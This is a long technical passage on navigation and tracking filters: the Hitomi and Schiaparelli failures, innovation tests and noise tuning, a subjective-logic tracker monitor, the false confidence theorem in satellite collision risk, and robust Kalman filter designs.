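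Cantone and Chirkis give a small example in which two bad early readings lead a filter to reject good ones. A vehicle stands still at 1 foot, and ten noisy readings of its position average 0.96 feet. The filter has almost no process noise and a one-sigma gate. It accepts the first two readings, 0.6 and 0.2 feet, because its initial variance is huge, and its computed variance then falls sharply. It rejects the fourth reading, which is exactly right, and accepts only two more, 0.6 and 0.4 feet. The four accepted readings average 0.45 feet. Cantone and Chirkis blame the gate, which is far too strict, but the sharp fall in variance after two bad readings also contributed.

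As with the buoy in the current, Hitomi's wrong bias made the prediction drift steadily. Its gate was fixed at 1 degree, so it didn't widen at all. Cantone and Chirkis claim that errors in a filter's starting covariance are not crucial, because the covariance should become reasonable after a few cycles. That depends on the readings continuing until the filter settles, and on Hitomi they stopped before then.

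### From a slow rotation to a break-up

Hitomi carried a sun sensor that could have exposed the error, but the fault-detection software calculated the sun's direction from the same faulty attitude estimate. The satellite normally kept its solar panels within 30 degrees of the sun. JAXA says that the sensor's linear range was only 20 degrees, so the designers feared that using it would interrupt observations with needless switches to a safe mode. By the last contact, the real angle to the sun was about 123 degrees.

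The designers had also considered an automatic alarm for when star-tracker data went unused. They instead left it to ground staff to watch a count of skipped updates in the telemetry, but JAXA found that nobody had communicated the procedure properly. Overseas stations made contact at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, and the data showed the wrong attitude each time. But since 17 March, JAXA had been using those stations only to measure the satellite's distance, not to monitor telemetry.

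Meanwhile, the reaction wheels were accumulating angular momentum. Electromagnets normally remove it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but this requires the correct attitude. By the last contact the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120. Shortly after 10:06 they passed the limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that finds the sun with the sun sensor and steers with thrusters.

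The safe mode should have saved the satellite, but the thruster settings were wrong. JAXA had needed new settings in late February because extending the optical bench, a long boom carrying instruments, changed Hitomi's mass distribution. An operator at a support company copied numbers from one software tool into another without converting the negative values to positive ones, which the second tool required. Nobody checked the result in the simulator. With these settings, the thrusters sped up the rotation. JAXA estimates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second and the optical bench at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. Hitomi broke up at about 10:37, nearly six and a half hours after the filter reset.

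### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars to practise for a later mission. It had a single inertial measurement unit (gyroscopes and accelerometers), a radar altimeter and a sun sensor. *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software used the sun sensor only to work out the lander's attitude when it woke from hibernation. After that, the software calculated the attitude by adding up gyroscope readings.

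*ExoMars 2016*, the public report of the ESA inquiry chaired by Tolker-Nielsen (2017), traces the loss of Schiaparelli to the moments after its parachute opened on 19 October 2016. The lander swung back and forth about 2.5 times a second and turned faster than one gyroscope axis could measure. The inertial unit set a flag to show that it was saturated, and while the flag was set, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning at exactly the maximum measurable rate.

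The saturation lasted about one second, according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016). During that time the lander was swinging back and forth, but the software integrated a constant rotation in one direction. This produced an attitude error of about 165 degrees, so the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down.

The swinging soon died away, and the radar came on and correctly measured the distance to the ground. The software calculated altitude by multiplying this distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. At an estimated angle of 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

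The software compared the radar with the inertial estimates, and the comparison failed for more than five seconds. Tolker-Nielsen found that the designers had considered only a radar fault as a possible cause. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without its radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway and kept the wrong attitude.

The lander's estimated altitude was below ground, which met the condition for releasing the parachute. The thrusters then fired, and the software was set to shut them off once the lander's combined energy from height and speed fell below a threshold. The negative altitude made that energy negative, so the software shut them off after three seconds, the shortest time it allowed. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres a second.

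### How far the error models were to blame

Wrong assumptions about error explain Hitomi's slow rotation and the lockout. The high gain after a reset was safe only if star-tracker readings kept coming, and the 1-degree rule was based on the assumption that any large disagreement was the tracker's fault. People had noticed both weaknesses. A review committee confirmed before launch that the bias estimate jumped, and later discussions ended in a decision not to retune the filter, although not every member agreed. JAXA also counts 19 earlier episodes in orbit when the tracker dropped out or its data became invalid. The tracker's settings were still due to be adjusted.

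The break-up itself was mainly an operational failure. According to JAXA, the thruster safe mode was meant to leave the satellite facing the sun and waiting for commands. With correct thruster settings, Hitomi would probably have survived its attitude error. JAXA found no particular fault in manufacturing or the system tests, but criticised the planning of the star tracker's verification, the design priorities, the training of operators and the unclear division of responsibility between JAXA and its contractors.

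The error model was more directly involved in Schiaparelli's failure. When a gyroscope saturates, its reading shows at most that the true rate is beyond the limit. The error in the reading depends on the motion and lasts as long as the saturation. The software treated the limit as an accurate measurement. The project team believed that the saturation flag would stay set for only 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have produced an error of two or three degrees. Tolker-Nielsen thinks the landing would probably have succeeded in that case, and he calls the flag's persistence the fundamental cause.

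Testing could have revealed this, but nobody measured the persistence when accepting the unit or, after delivery, tested how it behaved in saturation. The lander's software followed its specification, including a sign error that post-flight tests showed had no effect on the outcome.

The project relied heavily on Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model thousands of times with randomly varied conditions. Its parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy at supersonic speed, which the inquiry found could by itself explain the high rates. More runs cannot reveal such an error, because every run uses the same assumptions. Even so, the simulations had shown that rates above 150 degrees a second were possible, and the team left too little margin. NASA's more detailed parachute model produced many cases that would have saturated the unit.

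### What the inquiries and the Navy advise

JAXA recommends that software not stay long in a state where it rejects the star tracker and relies on its own estimate. If star-tracker data are unavailable, fault detection should use direct measurements such as sun sensor output or solar panel power. Operators should normally send only control settings that engineers verified before launch, and should test any others in a simulator. JAXA also decided to give project management and scientific leadership to different people, and to require independent software checks.

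The most relevant of Tolker-Nielsen's 16 recommendations concern plausibility checks. Software should reject a negative altitude, a fall from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within one second, or a downward acceleration greater than gravity. It should also check the attitude, since the radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible with the lander upside down. Integrity monitoring in aviation also relies on comparing independent measurements. The inquiry believes that the lander might have been able to land even after the saturation, by using the radar to work out which way was down. It also recommends that worst-case analysis be used alongside Monte Carlo simulation, and that equipment suppliers validate the mathematical models of their own products.

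Cantone and Chirkis suggest setting a gate at five standard deviations or more, so that it removes failed sensors and spikes but keeps unlikely valid readings. A gate this wide helps, but it still relies on the claimed variance. On the overconfident buoy filter, a five-sigma gate would at first reject 4 per cent of valid readings, although the nominal rate is less than one in a million. If a filter rejects everything, they advise engineers to check whether the gate is too strict or the process noise is set too low. The mitigations in their report include restarting the filter in flight, as well as instrument landing systems and the pilot's own view, neither of which could have helped either spacecraft.

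In a technical bulletin on navigation filters, NASA (2020) suggests repairs better suited to spacecraft. It says operators should be able to override the gate by command, restart the filter from a backup orbit estimate that no measurement has altered, and reset the covariance without changing the estimate. For the buoy in the current, resetting the claimed variance to 1,000 would widen the gate to about 95 metres and raise the gain almost to 1, so the next reading would bring the estimate back. But with the same process noise, the filter would soon start rejecting readings again. On Hitomi, a covariance reset alone would not have widened the gate, which was fixed at 1 degree, and operators could have sent a command only if someone had noticed the problem.

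JAXA's advice to limit how long software may reject a sensor is sensible, but a limit only helps if the software also re-estimates the state from evidence that does not depend on the old estimate. Schiaparelli's software had a five-second limit, after which it stopped rejecting the radar and combined the radar's readings with the same attitude estimate that had caused the disagreement.

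## A vehicle tracker that tests its own noise assumptions

A car that follows another vehicle must estimate the gap and the closing speed from noisy sensor readings. On the road it has no record of the true values, so it can check its tracker only by the innovations, the differences between the actual sensor readings and the ones the tracker predicted. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor from Ulm University that uses the innovations to test the tracker's noise assumptions and reports how much evidence it has collected.

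### What the innovations contain

Suppose the drifting buoy's true variances are q = r = 1, and the designer enters 0.0594 for q and 5.94 for r. Their ratio is 0.01, as it was for the filter that lagged behind the buoy, so the gain is again 0.095 and the actual error variance again settles at 4.57. The filter's computed innovation variance is now 6.56, almost exactly the actual 6.57. The mean NIS is therefore 1, and the filter would pass the usual test however long it ran, even though its computed error variance is 0.57, an eighth of the actual one.

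The fault is visible in the order of the innovations. Because the estimate lags, when one reading is downstream of the prediction, the next usually is too. Successive innovations have a correlation of 0.75, compared with zero for a correct filter, and the whiteness test would easily detect this in 100 readings.

The same correlation is enough to repair the filter. Let C₀ be the variance of the innovations and C₁ the covariance of each with the next. For the buoy with a fixed gain K, the filter equations give

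r = (1 − K)C₀ − C₁,

which here is 5.94 − 4.94 = 1. The prediction error then has a variance of C₀ − r = 5.57. Putting that through the update formula gives an actual variance of 4.57, and the difference between the two is q = 1. In practice C₀ and C₁ come from a finite run, so the answers are only approximate.

*On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering* (Mehra, 1970) gave a general method for estimating Q and R in systems whose equations and noise statistics do not change over time. As *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) describes it, the engineer guesses Q and R, runs the filter, and checks whether its innovations are white. If they are not, the engineer uses their correlations to estimate better values.

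Mehra's method can recover only part of Q. The engineer must know the form of Q, and the number of unknown elements must generally be less than n × m, where n is the number of state components and m the number of measured quantities. Equality can also work, as it does for the buoy, where n, m and the number of unknowns are all 1. A tracker that estimates position, speed and acceleration along a line from position readings has n × m = 3, but its full Q has six distinct elements.

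A smaller tracker, which estimates position and speed from position readings with r = 1, shows that the innovations don't determine how accurate the speed estimate is. If the random disturbances to position and speed are independent and each have variance 1, the best filter's speed estimate has an error variance of 1.95. If the position disturbance instead has variance 0.5 and a covariance of −0.5 with the speed disturbance, the error variance is 2.45. The best filter has the same gain in both cases and its innovations have the same statistics, so no test on the innovations can tell the cases apart.

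Mehra also showed that the best steady gain depends on only n × m linear combinations of the elements of Q, and he gave a procedure that finds the gain without finding Q. The procedure can therefore make a tracker's speed estimates as accurate as possible without showing how accurate they are.

Researchers have argued over the details ever since. Alspach (1972), in *Comments on 'On the identification of variances and adaptive Kalman filtering'*, found that Mehra's test needed modifying. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* reports that Odelson and colleagues found counterexamples in 2006 showing that Mehra's mathematical conditions were neither necessary nor sufficient. Half a century after Mehra's work, *On the Identification of Noise Covariances and Adaptive Kalman Filtering* still describes the conditions as disputed and proposes a condition based on the rank of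 a matrix of innovation covariances.

Correlated residuals can also reveal wrong coefficients in the motion and measurement equations. In *Analysis, Detection and Correction of Misspecified Discrete Time State Space Models*, El Kolei and Patras (2018) search for the coefficients that make a filter's residuals least correlated over time. In their simplest test, the true coefficients were 0.9 and 3, and the filter started with 0.8 and 2.8. Over 100 simulated runs of 500 readings each, the corrected values averaged 0.907 and 2.97. However, the reported mean squared errors imply that the corrected values in a single run were typically off by 0.08 and 0.2, hardly better than the starting errors of 0.1 and 0.2.

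### How the Ulm monitor collects evidence

The Ulm monitor uses subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's extension of probability theory, which distinguishes outcomes that are equally likely from outcomes whose likelihood is unknown. Giving every outcome the same probability could mean either, as *Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Source-Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems Using Subjective Logic* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2025) points out. An opinion in subjective logic has a belief for each outcome, a single uncertainty value for the lack of evidence, and a base rate for each outcome, which is the probability assumed before any evidence. The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1.

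The monitor works in six steps.

1. Normalise. It divides each innovation by its claimed standard deviation. If the tracker's assumptions are right, the result follows a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Sort. The designer has split the standard Gaussian into W bins, and the monitor notes which bin the normalised innovation falls into.
3. Start empty. Before the first reading, every belief is 0 and the uncertainty is 1.
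4. Fuse. Each reading adds one piece of evidence for its bin.
5. Compare recent evidence with older evidence. A short-term opinion covers the latest readings and a long-term opinion covers those before. If they conflict too strongly, the monitor discards the long-term opinion, because the noise has probably changed. Otherwise it keeps both but slightly reduces the long-term beliefs.
6. Measure the conflict between the combined opinion and a reference opinion, which contains the Gaussian's own bin probabilities and has no uncertainty.

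If n_i of N readings have fallen into bin i, the belief in that bin and the uncertainty are

b_i = n_i / (W + N) and u = W / (W + N).

To compare two opinions, the monitor first turns each into ordinary probabilities by sharing out its uncertainty according to the base rates a_i, so that p_i = b_i + a_i·u. The degree of conflict between opinions A and B is then

DC = ½ Σ|p_i(A) − p_i(B)| × (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B).

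Suppose there are four bins, each with a probability and base rate of 0.25, and 16 readings fall into them as 7, 1, 2 and 6. The beliefs are 0.35, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and the uncertainty is 4/20 = 0.20. Dividing the uncertainty equally among the bins adds 0.05 to each belief, which gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35. These differ from 0.25 by 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, and half the sum of these differences is 0.25. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.20 gives a degree of conflict of 0.20. With 160 readings in the same proportions, the degree of conflict would be 0.30.

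A shortage of readings lowers the score both by moving the probabilities towards the base rates and by reducing the last factor. This makes the monitor cautious early on. The uncertainty depends only on the number of readings and bins, so it is not the probability that the monitor's verdict is wrong. After 35 readings, it is 0.10 with four bins and 0.36 with twenty, however well the readings fit the Gaussian.

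### Three simulated faults

Griebel and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated data from two sensors measuring one object's position along a line. The tracker assumed constant velocity and the same noise for both sensors. The short-term opinion covered 35 readings. At every step the monitor compared it with the long-term opinion, and discarded the long-term opinion if the conflict exceeded 0.25. The researchers set the discount on long-term beliefs to 1 per cent and do not state the number of bins. For comparison, they also computed a moving average of the NIS.

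In the first simulation, the measurement noise jumped at steps 105 and 210. Both methods detected the jumps after a short delay. The conflict score changed more sharply and stayed steadier while the assumed noise was wrong, whereas the average NIS dipped at times. The monitor's uncertainty also peaked after each jump because it had discarded its older evidence.

In the second, one sensor's noise drifted from 1 metre to 3 metres. The conflict score took about 40 steps to separate the drifting sensor from the healthy one. The average NIS of both sensors also stayed inside its 95 per cent interval until about then.

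The third simulation changed the motion instead of the sensors. The object braked from 35 to 5 metres a second, held that speed and then accelerated back to 35. Both methods detected the braking and the acceleration, which violate the assumption of constant velocity. The average NIS peaked at slightly different moments for the two sensors, and the conflict score was smoother.

These results support the modest claim that the monitor performs about as well as the average NIS and gives a cleaner signal in some places. The comparison is based on plotted curves from simulated faults, and Griebel and colleagues report no false-alarm or detection rates.

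Unlike the whiteness test, the method ignores the order of the innovations, because its bins record only how large they are. In the buoy filter with entries of 0.0594 and 5.94, the normalised innovations follow a standard Gaussian, so over a long run they fill the bins exactly as the reference predicts. Within a window of 35 readings they tend to fall on the same side of zero, which would raise the conflict score only erratically. The monitor would also count the 35 readings as 35 pieces of evidence, although they determine the average innovation only about as well as three independent readings would.

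### False detections and a derived threshold

Radar and cameras sometimes miss a real object and sometimes report objects that are not there, known as clutter. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a tracker that treats the detection closest to its prediction as the vehicle and the rest as clutter. A monitor keeps one opinion on the tracker as a whole and three more that separately test the assumed detection probability, measurement noise and clutter rate. If the tracker assigns no detection to the vehicle, the opinion on measurement noise gains no evidence.

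The reference distribution now combines the assumed detection probability, the clutter rate and the chi-square distribution. With perfect detection and no clutter, it reduces to the chi-square distribution of the ordinary NIS.

The 2022 version also replaces the hand-picked conflict threshold with a formula. For n readings, W bins and a chosen level α, the designer computes a margin d for each bin's probability, and then the threshold:

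d = z·√[(W − 1)/(W²n)], threshold = ½·W·d·n/(W + n),

where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability 1 − (1 − α)/(2W). With four bins and α = 0.95, z is 2.50. The threshold is 0.43 for 16 readings and 0.17 for 160. In the worked example, the 16 readings scored 0.20 and would not raise an alarm, but the 160 readings scored 0.30 and would.

Griebel and colleagues call α an error probability and say that a high value produces more false positives. In the formula as printed, a higher α raises the threshold and produces fewer, so α is a confidence level. The formula is also very conservative because it sets the threshold at the conflict that would result if every bin were off by the full margin at once. For 160 independent readings, the chance of a false alarm at a given check is at most about one in 5,000, though α = 0.95 suggests one in 20. But the monitor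 checks at every step, and the formula does not limit the chance of at least one false alarm during a drive, whereas sequential tests by betting do.

The test scenario simulated bad weather. Three sensors tracked one object in two dimensions, and only sensor 1 developed faults. Its noise rose from 0.75 metres to 3 metres between steps 100 and 200. Its clutter rate fell from an expected four false detections per step to two between steps 300 and 350, and its detection probability fell from 0.9 to 0.6 between steps 450 and 500.

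When the noise rose, the average NIS reacted fastest, but it also left its 99 per cent interval for sensor 2, which was healthy. The monitor's overall, detection and noise scores crossed their thresholds for sensor 1 only. Only the clutter score detected the fall in clutter. The detection score clearly showed the fall in detection probability, while the NIS rose only gradually.

The case against the NIS is weaker than it looks because the curves are averages over 200 runs, and accounting for that averaging makes the NIS interval very narrow. All the sensors update the same track, so sensor 1's errors probably raised sensor 2's innovations slightly, and a slight rise is enough to push the NIS outside such a narrow interval. The interval would be much wider for a single drive. The 2022 monitor's clearest advantage is that it can identify which assumption has failed.

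Griebel, Heinzler and colleagues later extended the method to nonlinear filters, again in simulation, in *Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Sensor Kalman Filters Based on Subjective Logic* (2023). Griebel, Dehler and colleagues applied it to several objects at once in *Self-Assessment for Multi-Object Tracking Based on Subjective Logic* (2024) and tested it on KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car's sensors. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Based on Subjective Logic Self-Assessment* (2024) uses the scores to adjust the filter's noise assumptions during operation.

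Orf and colleagues tested a related monitor on a real car, a converted Audi A6, in a tunnel. The car finds its position in three ways: by satellite navigation, from a map it builds with its own sensors, and by adding up its own movements. The monitor compares these three sources with one another instead of with an assumed Gaussian reference distribution. They conclude that the approach is feasible. However, it cannot detect an error that all three sources share.

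### What "without priors" leaves in

Unlike a Bayesian method, the Ulm monitor doesn't need a prior distribution for the noise variances. It still depends on many other assumptions, starting with the Gaussian reference. If a healthy sensor has heavy-tailed noise, the monitor will eventually report a conflict, even if the tracker works well.

The base rates act as a prior. Orf and colleagues explain that an opinion is equivalent to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard Bayesian way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. In the worked example, the probability of 0.40 for the first bin is (7 + 1)/(16 + 4). A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior worth one reading per bin would get the same number.

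The threshold and the discount also matter. If the buoy receiver's error variance rises from 1 to 4 while the filter still assumes 1, the true difference between the old and new distributions of the normalised innovations is at most 0.23, however fine the bins. A test with the 2020 threshold of 0.25 would therefore detect this change only by chance.

An opinion with four bins and 96 readings has an uncertainty of 0.04. Discounting its beliefs by 1 per cent raises the uncertainty to 0.05, which corresponds to only 77 readings. If the monitor applies this discount at every step, the long-term opinion never holds more than the equivalent of about 18 readings, half as many as the short-term opinion holds.

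### Worse tracking and lower computed risk

Subjective logic lets a monitor assign little belief to both a claim and its opposite. Ordinary probabilities do not allow this, because the two must add up to 1. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) argues that this rule makes the standard calculation of satellite collision risk misleading.

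A tracking filter estimates where two satellites will be at their closest approach and gives a covariance for the estimates. The analyst treats these as a Gaussian distribution for the true separation. The collision probability is the probability that this distribution gives to separations smaller than R, the combined radius of the two satellites. The calculation takes place in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. If the separation has the same standard deviation S along both axes of that plane, and S is much larger than R, the probability is approximately

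(R² / 2S²) · exp(−D² / 2S²),

where D is the estimated miss distance.

With R = 20 metres and D = 200 metres, the collision probability is about 0.0037 when S = 141 metres and about 0.00005 when S = 2 kilometres. The worse tracking reduces the computed risk by a factor of more than 70, an effect that engineers call probability dilution. It occurs because the distribution spreads over a larger area while the satellites stay the same size.

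Balch and colleagues point out that dilution would be correct if the motion itself were random. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one of them in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely. Poor tracking data have no such effect because they don't change either satellite's path.

At S = 2 kilometres, the calculated collision probability is only 0.00005 even when the estimate is a direct hit. An analyst who takes the calculated probability at face value will be at least 99.995 per cent confident that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres and grow to kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

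Some operators compensate by acting on small probabilities. Balch and colleagues cite a NASA group that treats anything above 0.00044 as high risk. This threshold detects 91 per cent of impending head-on collisions when S is ten times R, 65 per cent when S is twenty times R, and none when S is more than about 34 times R. For satellites with a combined radius of 20 metres, that limit is an uncertainty of about 675 metres. No single threshold gives a constant detection rate, because the rate depends on the quality of the data.

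### The false confidence theorem

The theorem generalises the satellite example to any method that turns data into a probability density with a finite peak, which includes most Bayesian posteriors. For any true state, any level of belief below 1 and any frequency below 1, some false claim about the state receives at least that level of belief at least that often.

The proof uses a region around the true state that is small enough, given the density's peak, to receive little probability. The claim that the state lies outside this region is false, but it receives the remaining probability, which is nearly 1.

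The theorem applies even to a correct filter. The correctly tuned buoy filter has a claimed variance of 0.618, so its probability density never exceeds 0.51 per metre. Whatever the readings, it therefore assigns a probability of at most about 0.01 to the 2-centimetre interval centred on the buoy's true position, and at least about 0.99 to the false claim that the buoy is outside that interval.

The theorem is easiest to dismiss for claims that no operator needs to decide, such as whether a buoy is within a centimetre of some point. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of such claims is in a sense obvious, and says this is partly why most statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously. But he argues that the problem extends to less trivial claims. For Gaussian estimates, he proves that it affects claims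 that the state lies outside a curved convex region, such as a disc, when the true state is on the region's edge.

In one of his examples, an object is exactly 1 unit from the origin of a plane, and each coordinate of the estimate has an error variance of 1. The false claim that the object is more than 1 unit away always gets a probability above 0.6. The claim that two satellites will miss each other is also a claim that their separation lies outside a disc. Claims with a straight boundary, such as "the buoy is downstream of the marker", do not have this problem.

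### Beliefs that need not add up to one

Martin and Liu propose a different requirement for statistical methods. For any false claim and any α, the chance that the data lead to a belief of 1 − α or more in that claim must be at most α. For example, a belief of 0.99 or more in a false claim can occur at most 1 per cent of the time. Martin uses the term inferential model for any rule that turns data into degrees of belief about claims, and calls the model valid if it meets this requirement. Some valid models use no prior distribution.

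Martin's earlier *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) argues that avoiding false confidence for every claim requires giving up additivity, the rule that belief in a claim and belief in its opposite add up to 1, but that giving it up is not enough. The Ulm monitor's opinions, for example, are not additive, but their uncertainty comes from counting readings, and that count does not limit how often the monitor assigns high belief to a false claim.

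An analyst can build a valid model from an ordinary confidence region. Suppose a 99 per cent region contains the true state in 99 per cent of repetitions. The analyst assigns a belief of 0.99 to every claim that is true throughout the region and 0 to every other claim. A false claim can receive 0.99 only when the region does not contain the true state, so this happens in at most 1 per cent of repetitions.

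A finer version uses nested regions, one for every confidence level. The plausibility of a possible state is the chance that, if it were the true state, an estimate would land at least as far from it as the actual estimate did. A claim is as plausible as the most plausible state it includes, however many states it includes. The belief in a claim is 1 minus the plausibility that the claim is false.

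In the satellite example, the most plausible collision is at the near edge of the disc, 180 metres from the estimate, and its plausibility is exp(−180²/2S²).

| Position uncertainty S | Collision probability | Plausibility of a collision | Belief that the satellites are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.00003 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 141 m | 0.0037 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 500 m | 0.0007 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

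The collision probability is nearly the same in the first and last rows, but the plausibility is much lower in the first, where good tracking has almost ruled out a collision, than in the last, where tracking is so poor that almost nothing can be ruled out. The belief in a collision is 0 in every row because the best estimate is always a miss. An operator who manoeuvres whenever the plausibility exceeds 0.01 will fail to manoeuvre on at most 1 per cent of real collision courses, whatever the value of S.

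Balch and colleagues propose drawing an uncertainty ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvring if the ellipsoids overlap. The operator sets their size according to how much risk is acceptable. In their example, each ellipsoid extends four standard deviations and has a 99.9 per cent probability of containing its satellite. The rule then limits collisions to at most 0.227 per cent of encounters, even if the satellites were on a collision course every time.

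The drawback of this protection is that the ellipsoids can overlap even when the estimated miss distance is large. If S is 2 kilometres and the two satellites contribute equally to it, ellipsoids of that size overlap whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 11 kilometres. Balch and colleagues say that an overlap means only that a collision is still plausible, and that a prudent operator with several days left will gather more data before deciding.

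### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept the theorem but deny that it matters. The theorem describes how often the data will mislead for a fixed true state, whereas a collision probability is the fraction of encounters producing such data that end in a collision. If the prior matches the real distribution of miss distances, that fraction is about one in 20,000 at S = 2 kilometres, because most pairs of satellites with such imprecise estimates pass well clear of each other. An operator who finds that risk too high can act at a lower threshold or pay for better tracking.

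The strength of the Bayesian reply therefore depends largely on whether the prior describes real frequencies. Balch and colleagues grant in a footnote that, if it does, one could also regard the resulting probability as an ordinary frequency. They object to priors that are only a convention, and Martin cites the statistician Fraser's point that Bayes's rule cannot turn hypothetical probabilities into real ones. For satellites, the usual flat prior is probably close to right over a few kilometres, so the Bayesian reply has some force. It is weaker for a one-off event that belongs to no known population.

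Balch and colleagues also concede that their result doesn't answer the old Bayesian criticism that a method with good error rates can still give plainly counterintuitive answers in particular cases. They advise checking each application for important claims that suffer from false confidence.

Both sides assume that the filter's covariance is correct. Balch and colleagues assume that the estimation errors are Gaussian and unbiased with the stated covariance, and note that this can fail if the prediction reaches too far ahead or the filter has an unmodelled bias. With the entries 0.0594 and 5.94, the buoy filter passes the mean NIS test, but an interval of four claimed standard deviations around its estimate misses the buoy in about 1 in 6 readings, compared with about 1 in 16,000 expected under those assumptions.

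## Robust, tuned and learned filters for tracking

An engineer can choose a filter that loses less accuracy when its noise assumptions are wrong, instead of testing those assumptions. With the buoy receiver that gives one very bad reading in a hundred, a single reading 15 metres from the prediction moves the ordinary Kalman filter's estimate by 9.3 metres. The engineer can reduce such errors by designing the filter for the worst noise in a specified set, assuming noise with heavier tails, estimating the noise variances during operation, or training the filter on recorded tracks.

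### Filters for the worst disturbance

An H-infinity filter assumes no noise distribution at all. It treats the buoy's movements w and the receiver's errors v as arbitrary sequences, as if an adversary had chosen them, and limits how much the estimate can suffer in proportion to their size. Leaving aside the error in the starting position, the guarantee for the buoy is

Σ(x_t − x̂_t)² ≤ γ² · [Σw_t²/q + Σv_t²/r],

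where x is the true position, x̂ is the estimate, and q and r are now weights that the designer picks. The designer makes γ² as small as possible.

With q = r = 1, the smallest possible γ² is 1. Suppose every reading is b. The buoy may be still at b with a perfect receiver, or still at zero with a receiver that is always off by b. In the first case there is no disturbance, so the guarantee allows no error and the filter must estimate b. In the second case that estimate makes the two sums equal, so γ² cannot be below 1. The simplest filter with this guarantee repeats each reading, so its error is always v.

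Such a filter is a poor choice if the noise is random with variance 1. Its mean squared error is then 1, compared with 0.618 for the Kalman filter, whose worst-case γ² is only 1.38. A designer who accepts γ² = 1.1 gets a gain of 0.79 and a mean squared error of 0.70. Kargin, Malik and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite-Horizon*, note that H-infinity filters can be too conservative when disturbances are random, because they ignore what the designer knows about the distribution.

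With these weights, the H-infinity filter worsens the effect of the occasional bad reading. At a gain of 0.79, the reading that is 15 metres out moves the estimate by 11.9 metres. The guarantee still holds because that reading also adds about 225 to the right-hand side of its inequality.

### A set of noise distributions

A distributionally robust filter uses some knowledge of the noise without trusting it completely. The designer starts from a nominal distribution P₀, perhaps measured in a laboratory, and considers every distribution P within a distance ρ of it. The filter is the solution of a minimax problem:

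minimise over filters the maximum over P of E_P[Σ(x_t − x̂_t)²].

The choice of distance matters a good deal. In 2013, Levy and Nikoukhah used relative entropy, the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the nominal one. If the nominal receiver noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the designer allows a relative entropy of up to 0.1, the worst allowed noise is Gaussian with variance 1.77.

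Kargin and colleagues object that relative-entropy sets are too restrictive because they contain only distributions that cover the same values as the nominal one. For example, if a receiver rounds to the nearest centimetre, its errors have infinite relative entropy from any Gaussian, although the rounding hardly matters.

They use the Wasserstein-2 distance instead, which is the smallest root-mean-square shift that turns errors drawn from one distribution into errors drawn from the other. The errors here are in metres, so the distance is too. Rounding to the nearest centimetre shifts a reading by at most 0.005 metres, so the rounded distribution is within 0.005 metres of the original.

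Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors built a Kalman filter on Wasserstein sets in 2018. As Kargin and colleagues describe it, for each reading the filter finds the least favourable joint Gaussian distribution of the state and the reading, minimises the error for that distribution, and carries the worst-case covariance into the next step. They point out that this gives no guarantee over a whole track, or against noise that is non-Gaussian or correlated over time.

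A root-mean-square shift of ρ can raise the root-mean-square size of the buoy's receiver noise from √r to at most √r + ρ. If only this noise is uncertain and its errors are independent, the minimax filter is the ordinary Kalman filter with a measurement noise variance of (√r + ρ)². This amounts to the conservative bound from the orbit filters, with ρ determining how far to overstate r.

### Choosing the radius

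Kargin and colleagues assume the designer specifies the radius. Suppose the designer has 50 laboratory readings. There is a 60 per cent chance that none is bad, in which case the noise looks Gaussian with a variance near 0.5. Fifty readings determine a Gaussian standard deviation to within about 20 per cent, so a radius of 0.14 metres looks sufficient.

The true noise, with its one bad reading in a hundred, is at least 0.29 metres away, so it lies outside the set. The filter designed for the smaller radius has a gain of 0.67 and a guaranteed bound of 0.48 on its error variance, but the actual error variance is 0.63. The estimate is still close to the best a linear filter could do, so the main problem is that the bound is wrong. If salt on the antenna later raises the receiver's variance to 4, the actual error variance reaches 2.2 while the bound stays at 0.48.

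A radius of 0.64 metres is large enough to include the true noise. The gain falls to 0.52, and the claimed variance of 0.94 is now a valid upper bound on the actual variance of 0.65. However, a reading 15 metres out still moves the estimate by 7.7 metres, and adjusting the radius can't fix this. Kargin and colleagues prove that a linear filter solves their minimax problem when the nominal distribution is Gaussian, and a linear filter moves the estimate by the same fraction of the difference between the reading and its prediction, however large that difference is.

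### Guarantees over a long track

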